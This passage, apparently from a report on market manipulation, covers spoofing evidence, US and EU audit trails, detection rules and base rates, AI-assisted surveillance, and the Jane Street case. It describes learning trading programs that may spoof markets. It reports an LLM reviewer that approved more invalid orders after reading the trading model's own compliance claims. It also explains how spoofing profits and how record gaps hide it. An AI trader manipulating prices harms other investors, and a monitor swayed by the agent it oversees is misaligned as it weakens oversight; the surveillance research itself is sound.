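For evidence from a real market, Nandi and colleagues examined five Nasdaq stocks on one day in June 2012. They measured the imbalance in the order book as the volume of bids minus the volume of offers, divided by their sum. The imbalance is 0 when the two volumes are equal and 1 when there are only bids. They estimated how well it predicted the change in price over the following seconds.

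For Microsoft, an imbalance of 1 predicted a price rise of 0.48 half-spreads after one second and about two half-spreads after ten. The figures for Intel were similar. In the invented spoof, the half-spread was one cent, and false bids brought the book to 7,200 shares bid against 1,200 offered, an imbalance of 0.71. The Microsoft estimates imply that this would raise the price by about a third of a cent after one second and 1.4 cents after ten, but the best bid in the example rose six cents, from $10.00 to $10.06. One display of orders would probably not cause a rise that large, though a spoofer might get closer by repeatedly raising the false bids.

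For Apple, Amazon and Google, the one-second effect was at most 0.03 half-spreads. But their spreads were several cents wide, and the effect in cents was similar for all five shares.

These figures may overstate what a spoofer could achieve. A book full of bids often reflects real demand, or news that would have raised the price anyway. To isolate the effect of the orders themselves, Nandi and colleagues ran a test in ABIDES, the open-source simulator Byrd had also used, with a standard population of 1,116 traders. Their test program displayed orders just behind the best price and cancelled them without trading.

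The price moved in the expected direction by about 0.09 half-spreads within one second and roughly 0.5 half-spreads within five seconds. Displaying six times as many shares added hardly any effect. Orders placed five price steps from the best price barely moved the price in the first second. Part of the movement may also have occurred because the displayed orders absorbed other people's trades, which doesn't require anyone to be misled.

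In Byrd's market, by contrast, larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit, and their distance from the best price did not matter. Both studies used the same simulator, so the mix of traders probably explains much of the difference. A market is easier to spoof when many of its traders react to the order book.

A smaller price response also changes when a learning program would find spoofing worthwhile. Nandi and colleagues searched for profitable spoof-like sequences in a simulator with price responses fitted to the Nasdaq data. The false orders helped, but the sequences still lost money overall because the trader had to pay the spread on each real trade. A program that seeks profit and has no order to fill might therefore give up on spoofing in such a market. A program told to sell 1,000 shares has to pay the spread anyway, so even a third of a cent per share would be an improvement.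 Accidental spoofing is thus more likely in ordinary execution programs, which carry out large orders for investors, than Byrd's results suggest.

Spoofing is probably less profitable in real markets than in the simulations, but human spoofers do make money from it. Byrd cites a study of Korean exchange data that found widespread spoofing aimed at moving prices. Mingran Wang's spoofs earned about $430 each in thinly traded receipts, where a large false order stands out more than it would in Microsoft shares.

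The order-book estimates do not measure how far words can move a price, and the false tariff post described earlier moved the whole US stock market within minutes.

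## Recording every order and knowing who placed it

The researchers ran the markets in these experiments, so they had a record of every order and knew which trader had sent it. In a real market, regulators have to assemble that record, called an audit trail, from many exchanges and brokers. It should include every order, change, cancellation and trade, with the exact time and who was responsible. A detector can miss an obvious scheme if any of these is left out.

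### How a missing field hides a spoof

The log below shows an invented spoof, smaller than the earlier one. The best bid is $10.00, and account A wants to sell 1,000 shares.

| Time | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.100 | A | Enters a bid for 3,000 shares at $9.99 |
| 10:00:00.104 | A | Enters a bid for 3,000 shares at $9.98 |
| 10:00:02.350 | B | Enters a bid for 1,000 shares at $10.01 |
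| 10:00:02.410 | A | Sells 1,000 shares to B at $10.01 |
| 10:00:02.430 | A | Cancels the bid at $9.99 |
| 10:00:02.431 | A | Cancels the bid at $9.98 |

The pattern is easy to see when the record includes every field. A displayed bids for 6,000 shares, B raised the best bid by a cent, and A sold to B and withdrew both bids within 21 milliseconds.

Without the account column, the same six lines could describe unrelated, honest traders, one who wanted to buy but gave up and another who sold to B.

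Without the cancellations, A appears to have bid for shares at one price and sold at a higher one, as market makers routinely do. A record of only completed trades would show just one ordinary sale at $10.01.

Rounding the times to the nearest second puts the last four events at 10:00:02. A could then argue that it cancelled its bids before B's order arrived, so the bids could not have influenced B.

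Prices and sizes may matter less than one would expect. Byrd's detector did not use them, but he had already grouped the actions by trader and put them in the right sequence.

An account number is also not enough if A places the false bids through one broker and sells through another. Each broker's log would look normal on its own. To catch this, a regulator needs an identifier that stays the same wherever the customer trades.

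### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States keeps such a record for shares and exchange-traded options in a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It grew out of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to CAT LLC (2026), the company through which the exchanges and FINRA run the database, the SEC concluded that it could not fully analyse that day's events from the existing records. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build the CAT, and in July 2024 they reported that it was complete.

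Regulators previously relied heavily on "electronic blue sheets", a system for requesting trading records from brokers. Blue sheets cover only completed trades. The CAT supplies the order changes and cancellations that investigators need for spoofing and layering cases, as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains.

Exchanges and brokers report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They record when they receive an order, pass it to another firm, change it, cancel it or execute it. Each firm gives the order its own number, and the CAT's software links these numbers under one identifier, so an investigator can follow an order from the customer through several brokers to the exchange.

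The CAT also gives each customer an anonymous identifier that is the same at every broker. With it, regulators could see that A's false bids and A's sale came from one person even if they went through different firms. SEC staff used the CAT to uncover an alleged scheme in which a trader made at least $47 million by repeatedly buying or selling ahead of a large firm's orders.

The CAT is too slow to stop a scheme in progress. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade, and regulators can see the raw data a day later. The corrected and linked version arrives on the sixth day. The CAT also leaves out futures, so it would miss the futures trades in a scheme that used them to move share prices.

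### What it costs

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. Trading activity, and especially the number of price quotes for options, had grown far beyond the forecast. The CAT received an average of 788 billion events a day in the first quarter of 2026, with a peak of 1.1 trillion.

| | 2016 forecast | 2026 |
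|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 58 billion | 788 billion (first-quarter average) |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $147 million (latest budget) |
| Cost per million events | $3.82 | $0.74 |

The last row assumes 252 trading days and steady volumes. On that basis, the trail costs 2.6 times as much as the SEC expected but handles nearly 14 times as much data. The overrun therefore reflects an underestimate of trading activity more than waste, although the figures exclude what brokers spend on their own reporting systems.

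Much of the recent saving came from keeping or processing less data. A March 2026 SEC order, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System*, approved several such cuts. The operators may now delete most data after three years, and quotes from options market makers after six months. CAT LLC expects the new deletion rules to save between $23.5 million and $32 million a year. A December 2024 change ended the requirement to link those quotes into order histories. An investigator who suspects an options market maker of spoofing with its quotes will have to reconstruct the sequence, and may have only six months to start before the quotes are deleted.

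The three-year limit could also affect ordinary spoofing cases. Mingran Wang's spoofing began more than four years before the charges. If the limit had applied throughout the spoofing, investigators could have lost the first 20 months of CAT evidence by the time of the charges, unless they had already saved a copy.

The SEC refused to drop the anonymous customer identifier, although doing so would have cut cloud-computing costs by $6.5 million to $9 million a year. According to CAT LLC, most brokers wanted to keep it because regulators would otherwise send them many more requests for customer records. The Financial Information Forum, a trade group for financial firms, said the trail's core function was to follow one customer across accounts and brokers.

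### Removing the names

The original plan required brokers to report customers' personal details, including names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020. In February 2025 it let brokers stop reporting names, addresses and birth years for most American individuals. The SEC's January 2026 order, also titled *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System*, extended this to all customers, including companies and foreigners, and required the operators to delete the details they already held.

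The CAT creates the identifier without storing the customer's social security number. The broker converts the number into a code and sends the code to an isolated part of the CAT. Software there converts the code into the identifier, which the broker never learns. The same social security number always produces the same identifier, so regulators can still link a customer's trades at different brokers. A regulator who wants the customer's name has to ask a broker for it.

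The Financial Information Forum objected that somebody who stole the intermediate codes could reverse them. There are only a billion possible social security numbers, so a thief with a modern computer could run all of them through the same public formula in minutes and look for matches. The operators replied that they must keep the codes to recognise returning customers, and that very few staff can access the database that stores them. This answer is reasonable, but it means that security depends on keeping thieves out of the database rather than on the strength of the code.

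Another objection is that an official who learns who is behind an identifier can then follow all of that person's trades in shares and options, including those unrelated to the original inquiry. This worries SIFMA, the main trade association for American brokers. A group of exchanges replied that the identifiers contain no personal information, which is true but doesn't address what an official can do after obtaining the name. The SEC gave a more relevant reply, which was that its rules restrict access to the data and require logs of how officials use it.

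Some critics object to collecting the data at all. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* reports that SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce has defended people's right to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". Recording only suspects' orders would intrude on fewer people. But spoofing becomes suspicious only when somebody compares orders, trades and cancellations, so a regulator would usually have no suspect until it was too late to record the evidence.

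Removing names also forces investigators to rely more on blue sheets to identify customers. Brokers have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request, and the answers can include social security numbers in plain text. The SEC has urged the industry to build a faster system that would send only the details an investigator needs.

### A proposed federal takeover

In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the exchanges and FINRA. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. The proposal is open for comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

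Supporters hope a single accountable owner will control costs better. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the present structure for insular decisions and large overruns. There has also been a long dispute over who should pay. In July 2025 an appeals court struck down a funding plan because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, which splits each trade's CAT costs evenly among the exchange or other self-regulatory body and the two brokers involved.

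Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control* that the restructuring would cut annual costs by more than $100 million. The budget had already fallen by about $102 million between its first 2025 version and mid-2026. Another cut of that size would leave less than $50 million, so the figure probably describes savings already made.

CAT LLC is open to a transfer but wants to know what would happen if Congress provided too little money. Under the proposal, funding for the record used in many manipulation cases would depend on annual political negotiations.

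### Clocks and algorithm identifiers

A regulator needs firms' clocks to agree in order to combine their records. The SEC's proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Clocks used only for manual orders or for dividing trades among accounts could be off by up to one second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day.

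Two clocks can each be off by 50 milliseconds in opposite directions, which puts them 100 milliseconds apart. In the invented log, B's bid arrived only 60 milliseconds before A's sale, so the sale could appear to come first if the investigator had to rely on the two brokers' clocks. An exchange's own record would show the order of events in its book, but not the order of events across two exchanges.

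Since 2018, the EU has required firms using high-frequency techniques on its exchanges to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, which is 500 times tighter than the American proposal. The limit is generally one millisecond for other algorithmic traders and one second for people trading by voice.

European exchanges must also record who was behind each order and keep those records for at least five years. The records identify the client and the exchange member that submitted the order. Separate fields identify the person or algorithm within the member firm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm that decided how to execute it. Suppose a fund manager at a bank decides to sell shares and uses an execution program to place the orders. The record would list the manager in one field and the program in the other, so an investigator would know whether to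 question the manager or examine the code.

Europe has no central record of all orders like the CAT. Exchanges hold the order records and supply them to national regulators on request, while investment firms report completed trades to regulators by the end of the next working day. A European investigator may therefore find it easier than an American one to learn which program sent an order, but harder to follow a trader's unfilled orders across exchanges.

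The algorithm fields have two weaknesses when the trader is a learning program. First, they cover algorithms inside the exchange member, so a program that a private customer runs at home may appear only under the customer's identity. Second, the identifier belongs to a set of code or a trading strategy, but a learning trader can change its behaviour after more training while its code stays the same. To find out why it placed an order, an investigator would need its identifier, the exact version that was running at the time and the market data it received.

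### Orders that never reached surveillance

A firm can keep complete records and still fail to examine them. In March 2024 two American banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve, fined JPMorgan about $348 million for gaps in its trade surveillance. The bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues worldwide. The CFTC imposed a $200 million penalty that May, and the earlier fines could offset half of it.

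The CFTC's case centred on one American exchange. From 2014 to 2021, billions of order messages from that exchange never entered JPMorgan's surveillance system. More than 99% of them came from three large algorithmic trading firms that used the bank's access to the exchange. JPMorgan had assumed that data taken directly from an exchange was complete, so it had not checked what its system received.

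JPMorgan said that it had found no misconduct by employees and no harm to clients or the market. Even so, nobody had been looking for manipulation in those orders for about seven years. A detector raises no alerts about orders it never receives, so missing data looks the same as an absence of manipulation. A simple safeguard is to compare the number of orders an exchange received with the number that reached the detector. If the exchange counted ten million and the detector read nine million, staff know that a million orders are missing, even if they don't yet know whether the gap matters.

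### Recording what traders say

An order log shows what a trader did but rarely why, and it may not show that two traders had an agreement. Financial firms must therefore keep their employees' business messages too. American brokers must generally keep them for at least three years. EU firms must record telephone calls and electronic messages that are intended to lead to a trade, even if no trade follows, and keep them for five years, or seven if a regulator asks.

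Employees can get around these rules by using their own phones. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff had discussed business by text message and WhatsApp without keeping records. The same day, the CFTC announced more than $710 million in penalties for similar failures. The regulators did not have to show that any of the missing messages concealed manipulation. If they had to, a firm could escape punishment by destroying the evidence.

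The CAT still lacks the quotes and orders that some traders call out on exchange floors. Software can log a program's orders at little extra cost, but somebody has to type up spoken ones. The operators estimate that reporting them would cost between $64 million and $113 million a year in staff alone, a large sum beside the CAT's $147 million budget. The SEC considers the estimate too high and has set a deadline of July 2030, but it has permanently exempted spoken negotiations that take place away from the floor.

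## Detecting suspicious patterns in one market

A complete record of orders is too long for anyone to read. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's crude oil futures market alone generated about 9.4 billion messages in the year to June 2020. Surveillance teams therefore use detectors to pick out a small number of sequences for people to examine. Some detectors apply rules written by people, and others learn from examples. Manipulation is so rare that either kind can raise more false alerts than true ones, even if it misclassifies very few sequences.

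### Building a spoofing alert

In the invented log above, account A bids for 6,000 shares, sells 1,000 shares to another trader and then cancels the bids. A detector could use five measurements to look for this pattern. The thresholds below are also invented, and normal depth is the 1,200 shares that other traders were bidding for in the first spoofing example.

| Measurement | Condition for an alert | Account A |
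|---|---|---|
| Size relative to normal depth | At least 3 times | 5 times |
| Distance from the best price | At most 5 cents | 1 and 2 cents |
| Share of the order filled | Under 5% | 0% |
| Time to cancellation | Under 5 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Trade on the other side in between | Less than 1 second before the cancellation | 20 milliseconds before |

The detector compares size with normal depth because 6,000 shares would stand out in this book but not in one that usually holds 100,000. Some hand-written rules compare each order with historical averages, according to *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024). Distance matters because other traders react less to bids far from the best price. The trade on the other side shows how A could have gained from the bids.

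Each condition alone would flag many honest traders. A pension fund building a holding places unusually large orders. Patient investors bid a little below the best price, most limit orders go unfilled, and market makers cancel quickly when prices move.

Requiring all five conditions removes most of these traders, but some remain. Suppose a market maker bids for 4,000 shares at $9.99 and offers 4,000 at $10.02. When somebody buys 1,000 shares from it, the market maker takes this as a sign that the price is rising, so it cancels its bid and enters a new one at $10.00. It has sold shares and then cancelled a large, unfilled bid within milliseconds. If the bid was less than five seconds old, the market maker meets every condition in the table.

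A better rule would also check whether the trader replaced the cancelled bid and whether it was showing similar sizes on both sides of the book. The market maker did both, and A did neither. But even this rule could wrongly flag an investment firm if one of its fund managers is buying a share while another is selling it through the same account.

### The order-to-trade ratio

A cruder measure is the order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders a trader enters in a period divided by the number of trades it makes. Account A entered three orders (two bids and a sale) and made one trade, so its ratio is 3. A market maker that cancels 99.9% of its orders has a ratio of about 1,000. An alert based on this ratio would flag the market maker but not the spoofer.

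Counting shares instead of orders helps only a little. A entered orders for 7,000 shares and traded 1,000, a ratio of 7, which is still low for a fast trader.

The ratio is better suited to finding programs that flood an exchange with messages. It can also show that a program has changed. If a learning trader's ratio jumps from 20 to 200 after a round of training, its operator has good reason to investigate, although the new behaviour may be harmless.

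### A spoofing rule on real orders

Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, tested a hand-written rule on real trading. Their data covered 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011, with an anonymous identifier for each trader. They based the rule on American court cases. It flags a bid as a possible spoof if all of these are true:

- The trader eventually cancelled the bid.
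- The bid was higher than the best bid at the time.
- The trader entered it within one second after placing a sell order.
- It was for more shares than the sell order.
- The trader cancelled it within one second after the sell order traded or was withdrawn.
- The trader did not buy any shares in the second when it placed the bid.

The same rule applies to false offers, with buying and selling reversed. The last condition is mainly meant to exclude market makers, who tend to trade on both sides.

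On an average day, the rule flagged 128 orders per stock. The trader's order on the other side traded in only five of these cases. If every stock had an average day, the rule would flag about 16,000 orders across the sample, and an analyst who spent five minutes on each would need more than 1,300 hours. Reviewing only the cases where the other order traded would take about 53 hours, or roughly one working day for seven people. The real workload would be somewhat smaller, because several flagged orders can belong to one attempted spoof.

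Nobody has established how many of the flagged orders were spoofs, but Brogaard and colleagues have indirect evidence that some were. Almost half the companies also had shares listed in the United States, where the SEC could take action over manipulation. In the five days after the SEC publicised a manipulation case, flagged orders in those shares fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to shares listed only in Canada. Traders who feared prosecution apparently placed fewer of the orders that the rule flags. Honest traders may also have become more careful about how their orders looked, so the fall does not prove that the rule finds only spoofing.

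Trading was also more expensive when the rule flagged more orders. A one-standard-deviation increase in flagged orders was associated with a 28% rise in the effective spread, which measures how far trade prices are from the midpoint between the best bid and offer. Ordinary market making was associated with better trading conditions, which is some evidence that the rule was not just catching market makers.

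The rule would miss account A, whose bids fail two of the six conditions. They were below the best bid, and A entered them before its sell order. Brogaard and colleagues accept that their strict definition undercounts spoofing. ESMA, the EU's securities authority, says the false orders are often away from the best prices, which is almost the opposite of the second condition. Two reasonable rules can therefore classify the same orders differently.

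### Where trained detectors get their examples

A trained detector does not need anyone to choose the thresholds, but it usually needs examples labelled as honest or manipulative. Records of real orders don't come with these labels.

Prosecuted cases are the most trustworthy examples of manipulation, but there are few of them. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) concludes that they contain too little information to learn from, so software has to look for unusual patterns without labelled examples. Byrd cites a more hopeful result from Li, Wu and Liu (2017), who obtained data from Chinese regulators after enforcement actions and trained several kinds of detector to recognise the days on which spoofing had occurred. An investigator would still have to find the spoofing orders within those days. A detector trained on prosecutions may also learn to recognise only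 the kinds of spoofing that regulators already know how to catch, and if the examples labelled honest include spoofs that nobody noticed, it will learn to ignore them.

Researchers can label the data themselves. For *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* (2021), Tuccella, Nadler and Şerban applied thresholds to orders for the cryptocurrency ether on the Kraken exchange. Among orders from 9 March 2020, the thresholds identified only part of a long suspicious run, so the researchers marked its start and end by hand. The regular pattern suggested to them that one wealthy trader was using a fast program. These labels record the researchers' opinion, since no court had examined the orders.

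Weak supervision takes less work because approximate rules or other imperfect sources label many examples automatically. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* uses this approach because it may help a detector learn to recognise several forms of spoofing. The detector could learn something more general than the rules, but it could also learn their mistakes. If the rules always treat a sale followed by a cancelled bid as spoofing, the detector may learn to flag legitimate trading by market makers.

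Researchers can also create artificial examples of manipulation, so that they know exactly which orders are false. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) inserted spoofing orders into an hour of recorded trading in the cryptocurrency LUNA. The recorded traders could not react to these orders, so the data lacked the price movement that makes spoofing worthwhile. Byrd avoided this problem by simulating the whole market.

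The choice of data also limits what a detector can learn. Byrd cites an experiment by Leangarun and colleagues (2016) in which a neural network given only completed trades could detect a pump-and-dump but not spoofing.

### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts

Byrd's detector raised 36 false alerts on the roughly 505,000 honest sequences in its final test, a rate of 0.007%. More than 99% of its alerts were correct, but spoofs made up 3.2% of the test, which is probably far more than in a real market.

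The number of false alerts for each true one depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly manipulative:

false alerts per true alert = f × (1 − b) / (d × b)

Here f is the share of honest sequences that the detector flags, d is the share of manipulative sequences it catches, and b is the base rate.

Suppose one sequence in 100,000 is a spoof. Among 10 million sequences, the detector would catch practically all of the 100 spoofs. It would also flag about 713 honest sequences, so only about 12% of its alerts would be correct.

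| Base rate | False alerts per true alert | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (Byrd's test) | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7 | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 71 | 1.4% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. Nobody knows which row is closest to a real market, because undetected spoofs are not counted.

The volume of messages also makes detection harder. A detector with the same error rate, run on the 9.4 billion crude oil messages in sequences of 20, would raise about 33,000 false alerts a year, or roughly 130 every trading day. This estimate covers only one group of contracts and one form of manipulation, and its error rate was measured in a simulator that is probably easier than the real market.

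A surveillance team can reduce false alerts by making the detector stricter and accepting that it will miss more spoofs. This works reasonably well against persistent offenders. Mingran Wang's criminal case involved more than 3,000 instances of spoofing, so a detector that caught only 1% of them would still have raised about 30 alerts about the same trader. But a stricter detector is likely to miss someone who spoofs only once, even if the profit is large.

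Counting alerts per trader solves only part of the problem, because some traders trigger more false alerts than others. If a market maker's strategy resembles spoofing, the detector may flag it every day. Any fixed rule also becomes less effective as traders adapt to it.

### From an alert to a report

The analyst who receives an alert has to decide whether the activity has an innocent explanation. If account A were a client of the analyst's firm, the analyst could check whether A really wanted 6,000 shares, whether news arrived between the bids and the cancellations, and whether A had done the same thing before.

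The last check is easy to get wrong. *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (2024) points out that a conclusion from a trading pattern depends on being clear about the sample behind it. Suppose a trader sold shares on 200 occasions while it had a large bid in the book, and cancelled the bid within a second on 95% of them. If the trader also cancels 95% of its large bids that quickly when it hasn't sold anything, the sales may have nothing to do with the cancellations. If it cancels only 10% of those other bids that quickly, the pattern is much more suspicious.

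An analyst at a British firm who still suspects market abuse sends the FCA a suspicious transaction and order report. The type of abuse reported varies greatly by market. In the FCA's figures for 2025, manipulation accounted for 13% of the 3,421 reports about shares but 87% of the 187 about commodities. Fewer than 30 reports concerned currencies. *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*, an article by the compliance consultancy ACA Group, states that firms report too little in currencies and fixed income, so the low currency count may partly reflect poor detection.

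Firms filed 4,527 reports in 2024, according to ACA Group's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*, and 3,806 in 2025, a drop of 16%. It is unclear from the totals alone whether there was less suspicious trading, firms' detectors raised fewer false alerts, or firms missed more of it.

The FCA assesses every report and aims to do so within 30 days, according to its *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). It then usually closes the matter or opens a preliminary review to gather more information. It may also pass the report to a regulator abroad. The average time from receiving a report to the end of this process was 122 days in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 80 in 2024. On 30 September 2025, the FCA had 71 preliminary reviews open.

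Several thousand reports a year lead to a few dozen penalties at most. According to Financial Planning Today's *FCA issues more investment fraud warnings despite crime crackdown*, the FCA fined 12 people a total of £1.77 million for market abuse in about a year. The article also counts 17 criminal convictions, but these include fraud and money laundering as well as insider dealing.

This does not mean that almost all the reports were wrong, because several firms may report the same trader, cases take years, and the FCA may believe that someone manipulated a market without being able to prove it. According to ACA Group, more than 70% of market abuse investigations start from a report. But firms rarely learn whether a report was correct, so they have little reliable information for improving their detectors.

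### Using AI to review alerts

Regulators have begun to use AI in their own surveillance. According to AMLP Forum's *BaFin deploys AI to strengthen market abuse detection following Wirecard fallout*, the German financial regulator BaFin introduced AI systems to raise alerts and analyse markets, and says they have made it more accurate at identifying suspicious trading. The article does not give numbers for false alerts or missed cases, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy improved.

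Luo and colleagues measured how well language models do this kind of work. Alongside ReguSim, the trading simulation described earlier, they built ReguBench, a test with 900 marked trading records, half of them manipulative. The models had to decide whether each record was part of a manipulative pattern: wash trading, spoofing, pump-and-dump, marking the close or churning, which here means repeatedly buying and selling the same asset.

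For each decision, a model received the marked record and up to four records on either side. These showed the times, accounts, prices, quantities and directions, and whether an order had traded or been cancelled. In one spoofing example, an account cancelled seven large orders in a window of nine records, and its only two completed orders were for 49 and 52 shares. All four models in the test identified the spoofing.

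Luo and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of manipulative records that it finds. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Suppose 100 records are manipulative and a detector raises 150 alerts, 90 of them correct. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 72%. A detector that raised a single correct alert would have perfect precision, but its recall would be 1% and its F1 about 2%.

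In one version of the test, the account names contained hints about each account's role. A second version used neutral names but was otherwise identical. All four models did worse with neutral names, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

| Detector | F1, revealing names | F1, neutral names | Precision, neutral names | Recall, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% |
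| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Fable | 83.5% | 70.0% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.0% | 70.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% |
| Hand-written rules | Not reported | 70.0% | 79.7% | 72.2% |
| Trained detector | Not reported | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Each figure is an average over 45 small groups of records, so the overall F1 does not follow exactly from the overall precision and recall.

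The lower scores are the better guide to real surveillance, since manipulators do not choose account names that give them away. They also show that a test can overstate a language model's ability. A model that scored 83.5% with revealing names understood trading patterns much less well than that score suggested.

Kimi K3 and Claude Fable had almost the same F1 but would suit different jobs. Kimi found more of the manipulation but also raised more false alerts, which would leave analysts with more work. All four models reached at least 74.9% on spoofing, but three scored below 46% on pump-and-dump. A window of nine records may show too little of a scheme that involves building up a holding and then selling it.

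The trained detector in the last row was far simpler than any of the language models. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. Its 17 measurements were all calculated from the same nine records that the models saw. When Luo and colleagues also gave the models these measurements, Claude Fable's score fell by 3.5 points and the other three models' scores showed no clear change.

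The trained detector and the language models saw the same evidence, but the trained detector had learned from 900 other labelled records from the same generator, while the language models had no examples. The trained detector scored 100% on spoofing and on marking the close, which suggests that the generator's patterns were regular enough to learn almost perfectly. For marking the close, the language models also did not know when the trading period ended. Real manipulators vary more than a generator does, so the trained detector's lead could shrink in a real market. Still, a firm that has good labelled examples should try a simple trained detector before paying for a language model.

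None of these detectors could scan a whole market. Judging by its scores, the trained detector wrongly flagged almost 10% of the honest records in a test where half the records were manipulative. If only one record in 100,000 were manipulative, that error rate would produce more than 10,000 false alerts for each true one. Ordinary trading should be easier to judge, because the honest records in this test came from the same scenarios as the manipulative ones, but the error rate would still have to fall enormously.

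A language model could be more useful for reviewing alerts that another detector has raised. In the earlier calculation, Byrd's detector produced about seven false alerts per true one. Claude Fable found 75% of the manipulative records and wrongly flagged about 25% of the honest ones. If it reviewed those alerts with the same accuracy, analysts would see about 2.4 false alerts per true one, but the model would also discard a quarter of the true alerts. This estimate is optimistic because a detector is more likely than average to misclassify a sequence that another detector has misclassified.

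The result might also depend on the prompt's wording and arrangement. Changing these while keeping the task and evidence the same lowered Claude Fable's score by 8.1 points in one case and raised it by 1.9 in another.

The trader's own explanation may also sway the reviewer. Luo and colleagues took 256 orders that an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had placed in ReguSim. The simulator had rejected half of them for breaking its rules or for lack of cash, shares or borrowing capacity. Other models then judged whether each order was acceptable.

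When Claude Fable had only the rules, the account's state and the order, it accepted 8 of the 128 orders it should have rejected. When it could also read the trader's reasoning and statement of compliance, it accepted 19. Explicitly telling it to check the order against the rules reduced this to 2. It rejected no valid orders in any of the three conditions, so the instruction did not make it reject orders indiscriminately.

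The other three models showed no clear effect from the trader's explanation. All the mistaken approvals involved the account's resources or its total exposure, and none involved the price limit or the ban on reselling shares bought the same day. The explanation may have persuaded Claude Fable, or the extra text may just have distracted it from the arithmetic. In either case, a surveillance team can take the simple precaution of having the model judge the order before it reads the trader's explanation.

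## Schemes spread across markets, accounts and time

A detector that checks one account's orders in one market can miss a scheme whose parts look innocent on their own. A trader may lose money on shares to make more on options, or use one account to move a price and another to profit from it. To catch such a scheme, a detector must evaluate the parts together as one episode, a linked series of actions that may involve several accounts and last for months.

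### How a loss in one market pays off in another

A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when prices fall. Suppose a share index stands at 10,000 and a basket of its shares costs $10,000. A put to sell the basket for $10,000 that afternoon costs $50.

A trader buys 1,000 baskets so quickly that the index climbs to 10,100, and pays $10,070 per basket on average. A fall below 10,000 now looks less likely, so the price of the put drops to $15, and the trader buys 10,000 puts. The trader then sells all the baskets. Share prices slip as soon as the buying stops, so the baskets fetch only $10,010 on average. The index returns to 10,000 and, ignoring the time that has passed, the puts are worth $50 again.

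| | Shares | Options | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | $10,070,000 | $150,000 | $10,220,000 |
| Received | $10,010,000 | $500,000 | $10,510,000 |
| Result | −$60,000 | +$350,000 | +$290,000 |

An analyst who examines only the share trades will see a trader who bought high, sold low and lost $60,000. Viewed alone, the same trader's options position looks like a well-timed bet. The $350,000 came from the people who sold puts too cheaply, some of whom may never have traded the shares.

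The scheme works best when the options market is much larger than the share market, because the trader can move the index with a fairly small purchase and still find enough people to take the other side of a large options bet.

### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has accused the American trading firm Jane Street of running a very large scheme of this kind. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces SEBI's interim order of 3 July 2025. Jane Street denies the allegations, and no tribunal had ruled on them by late October 2026.

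The case centres on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, and on the days when options on it expired. On one such day, 17 January 2024, trading in the options was worth 353 times as much as trading in the shares, after adjusting for how strongly each option responds to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the index's largest shares, so most options traders relied on prices set in a much smaller market.

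The index opened about 3% lower that morning after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. By 11:47 Jane Street had bought ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and futures, more than any other trader. It accounted for 15% to 25% of all trading in most of the shares. Over the same period it built options positions that would profit if the index fell, equivalent to selling ₹321 billion of shares. From 11:49 until the close it sold nearly all the shares and futures it had bought. The firm made about ₹7.35 billion on options that day and lost ₹616 million on shares and futures, according to Punjab Kesari's *Jane Street Group penalised of over Rs 4000 crore by SEBI*.

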